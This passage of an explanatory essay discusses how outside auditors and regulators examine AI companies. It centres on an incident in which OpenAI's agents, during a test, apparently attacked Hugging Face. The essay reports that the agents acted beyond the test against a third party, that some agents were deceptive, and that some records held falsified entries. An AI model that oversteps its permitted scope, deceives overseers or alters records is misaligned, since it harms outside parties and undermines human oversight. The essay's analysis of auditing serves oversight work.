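The review doesn't fit any of the four levels. It was shorter than an AAL-1 audit and allowed less use of the main model, but the researchers got more detailed transcripts than many auditors do. Its scope was a larger limitation, because the agreement confined the researchers to what the agents did and why. Greenblatt explains that it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

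The public therefore knows about OpenAI's decisions mostly from the company's own report, which the outside researchers neither saw before publication nor checked. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. An internal team had noticed related problems about a month earlier.

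OpenAI also learned late that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence implicating its agents on 20 July.

OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both the missed warnings and the discovery fell outside those dates.

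OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know whether the on-call staff had authority to stop the test and how many similar warnings had proved harmless, a question that also applies to the testers' doubts about ChatGPT's flattering update. The alert records and a few interviews could answer both questions without access to the model. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

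### When the records are wrong

The outside researchers found falsified entries in some of the records, so investigators need to check logs before relying on them. A log is stronger evidence if whoever it describes could not have changed it. An investigator can ask who had permission to edit a log and whether somebody else holds a separate copy. In this case Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems and had already published an account based on it in July.

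Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random and comparing a company's private documents with its public ones. They would require tamper-evident logs across a company's whole infrastructure only at AAL-4. The breach suggests investigators may need similar logs, on a smaller scale, for ordinary incidents.

The volume of records is also a problem. Three people reading 1,300 long transcripts in six days would each have to read about 72 a day. The researchers relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case the AI's summary seriously understated how deceptive an agent had been. Using another company's model as well would reduce the risk that the AI reader shares the blind spots of the system under investigation, and people could read a random sample to check both models' work.

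An auditor can't check a record that the company never handed over. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, meaning to treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Financial auditors have similar rules. The threat of an adverse inference gives the company a reason to cooperate, but only if somebody reads the audit and acts on it.

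### Why companies limit access

Companies give three main reasons for restricting auditors' access, all of them reasonable: trade secrets, security and privacy. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send queries may be able to work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, use its answers to train a rival model, or find ways round its safeguards. An auditor with several clients could also carry one company's ideas to another. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

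Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their safeguards from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on laptops the company monitors, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. In company mergers, "clean teams" read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions those secrets could influence. Auditors can also run their tests in a sealed computing environment, where they can't copy the model and the company can't see the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

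These measures help prevent auditors from carelessly leaking secrets. They do much less for the public, because auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to explain how they reached their conclusions.

### More access, more redaction

METR's recent reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic show how such audits work in practice. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to be dangerous. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning about whether its models might act against people's intentions, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR published the results of a much deeper look at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far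 AI is speeding up the company's own research.

| Review | What METR could use | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's retraining tests, 2025 | Methods and results, within a narrow scope | OpenAI had to approve it |
| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with staff | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | The internal version of one report | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part |
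| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that it had |

Anthropic had the most control over the October review but redacted nothing. In November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The two reviews are hardly comparable, since the first drew on one report and the second on confidential information from across the company. But they suggest that readers may be least able to check the reviews based on the best evidence.

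The deep access did produce a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Readers can see that METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

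### Close to the company or independent of it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

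Those categories are narrower than the terms that still applied to the November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact anything non-public. It is not yet clear whether the new terms will leave more evidence in the published text of later reviews.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

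Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic has given up the veto, which answers part of the criticism, but it can still end the arrangement. That weakens the company's comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, because a bank can't remove an examiner for writing an unwelcome report.

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to protect auditors' independence:

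- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company.
- Payment should not depend on the findings.
- People who move between a company and its auditor should wait for a period first.
- No single client should provide a large part of an auditor's income.

In other industries that last limit is often 10% or 15% of annual fees. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers, so auditors might need other work or another source of funding. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. METR avoids the problem by not charging for these assessments, but it still needs the company to give it access.

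Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to a large number of outsiders with more independence and less access. An industry could use both, so that each checks the other. Embedded evaluators can read launch decisions and staff objections that outsiders never see. Outsiders can test the product from ordinary accounts and publish whatever they like, as the testers of the Kumma bear did. If outsiders find a serious fault that the embedded team missed or played down, people will want to know why.

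In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident, doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet, because companies seldom make structured claims about safety that an outsider could prove or disprove. This is a serious problem for claims about losing control of AI, where nobody has settled how to measure the danger. It is less serious for many social risks. For example, a company could promise that its chatbot will not flirt with accounts registered to children, and a tester could check that in an afternoon.

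### Who can demand the evidence

All these reviews depended on a company's consent. Some public authorities can insist, and several began to do so in 2026.

The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale since 2 August, The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, which would limit what the Commission can demand about them.

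In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it has good reason to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

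States can act too. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. A preservation request doesn't give investigators any records right away, but it makes it harder for a company to delete messages before anyone knows which ones matter.

Subpoenas usually follow a scandal. A duty to report incidents could alert the authorities earlier, and California's SB 53 imposes one on frontier developers. But the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach, which began in an evaluation, did not trigger the duty. Unequal hiring scores do not seem to qualify either, and a flattering chatbot seems to qualify only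 if someone is physically harmed. Brundage and colleagues also find that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act do not cover risks such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists to do the audits themselves. They would have private auditors do the work, while a public body approves the standards and disciplines auditors who fail to meet them, much as the United States supervises the accountants of listed companies. Some bills in the US Congress would require audits of frontier developers. Such a law could also answer Gyges' strongest objection if it prevented a company from dismissing an auditor whose findings it disliked.
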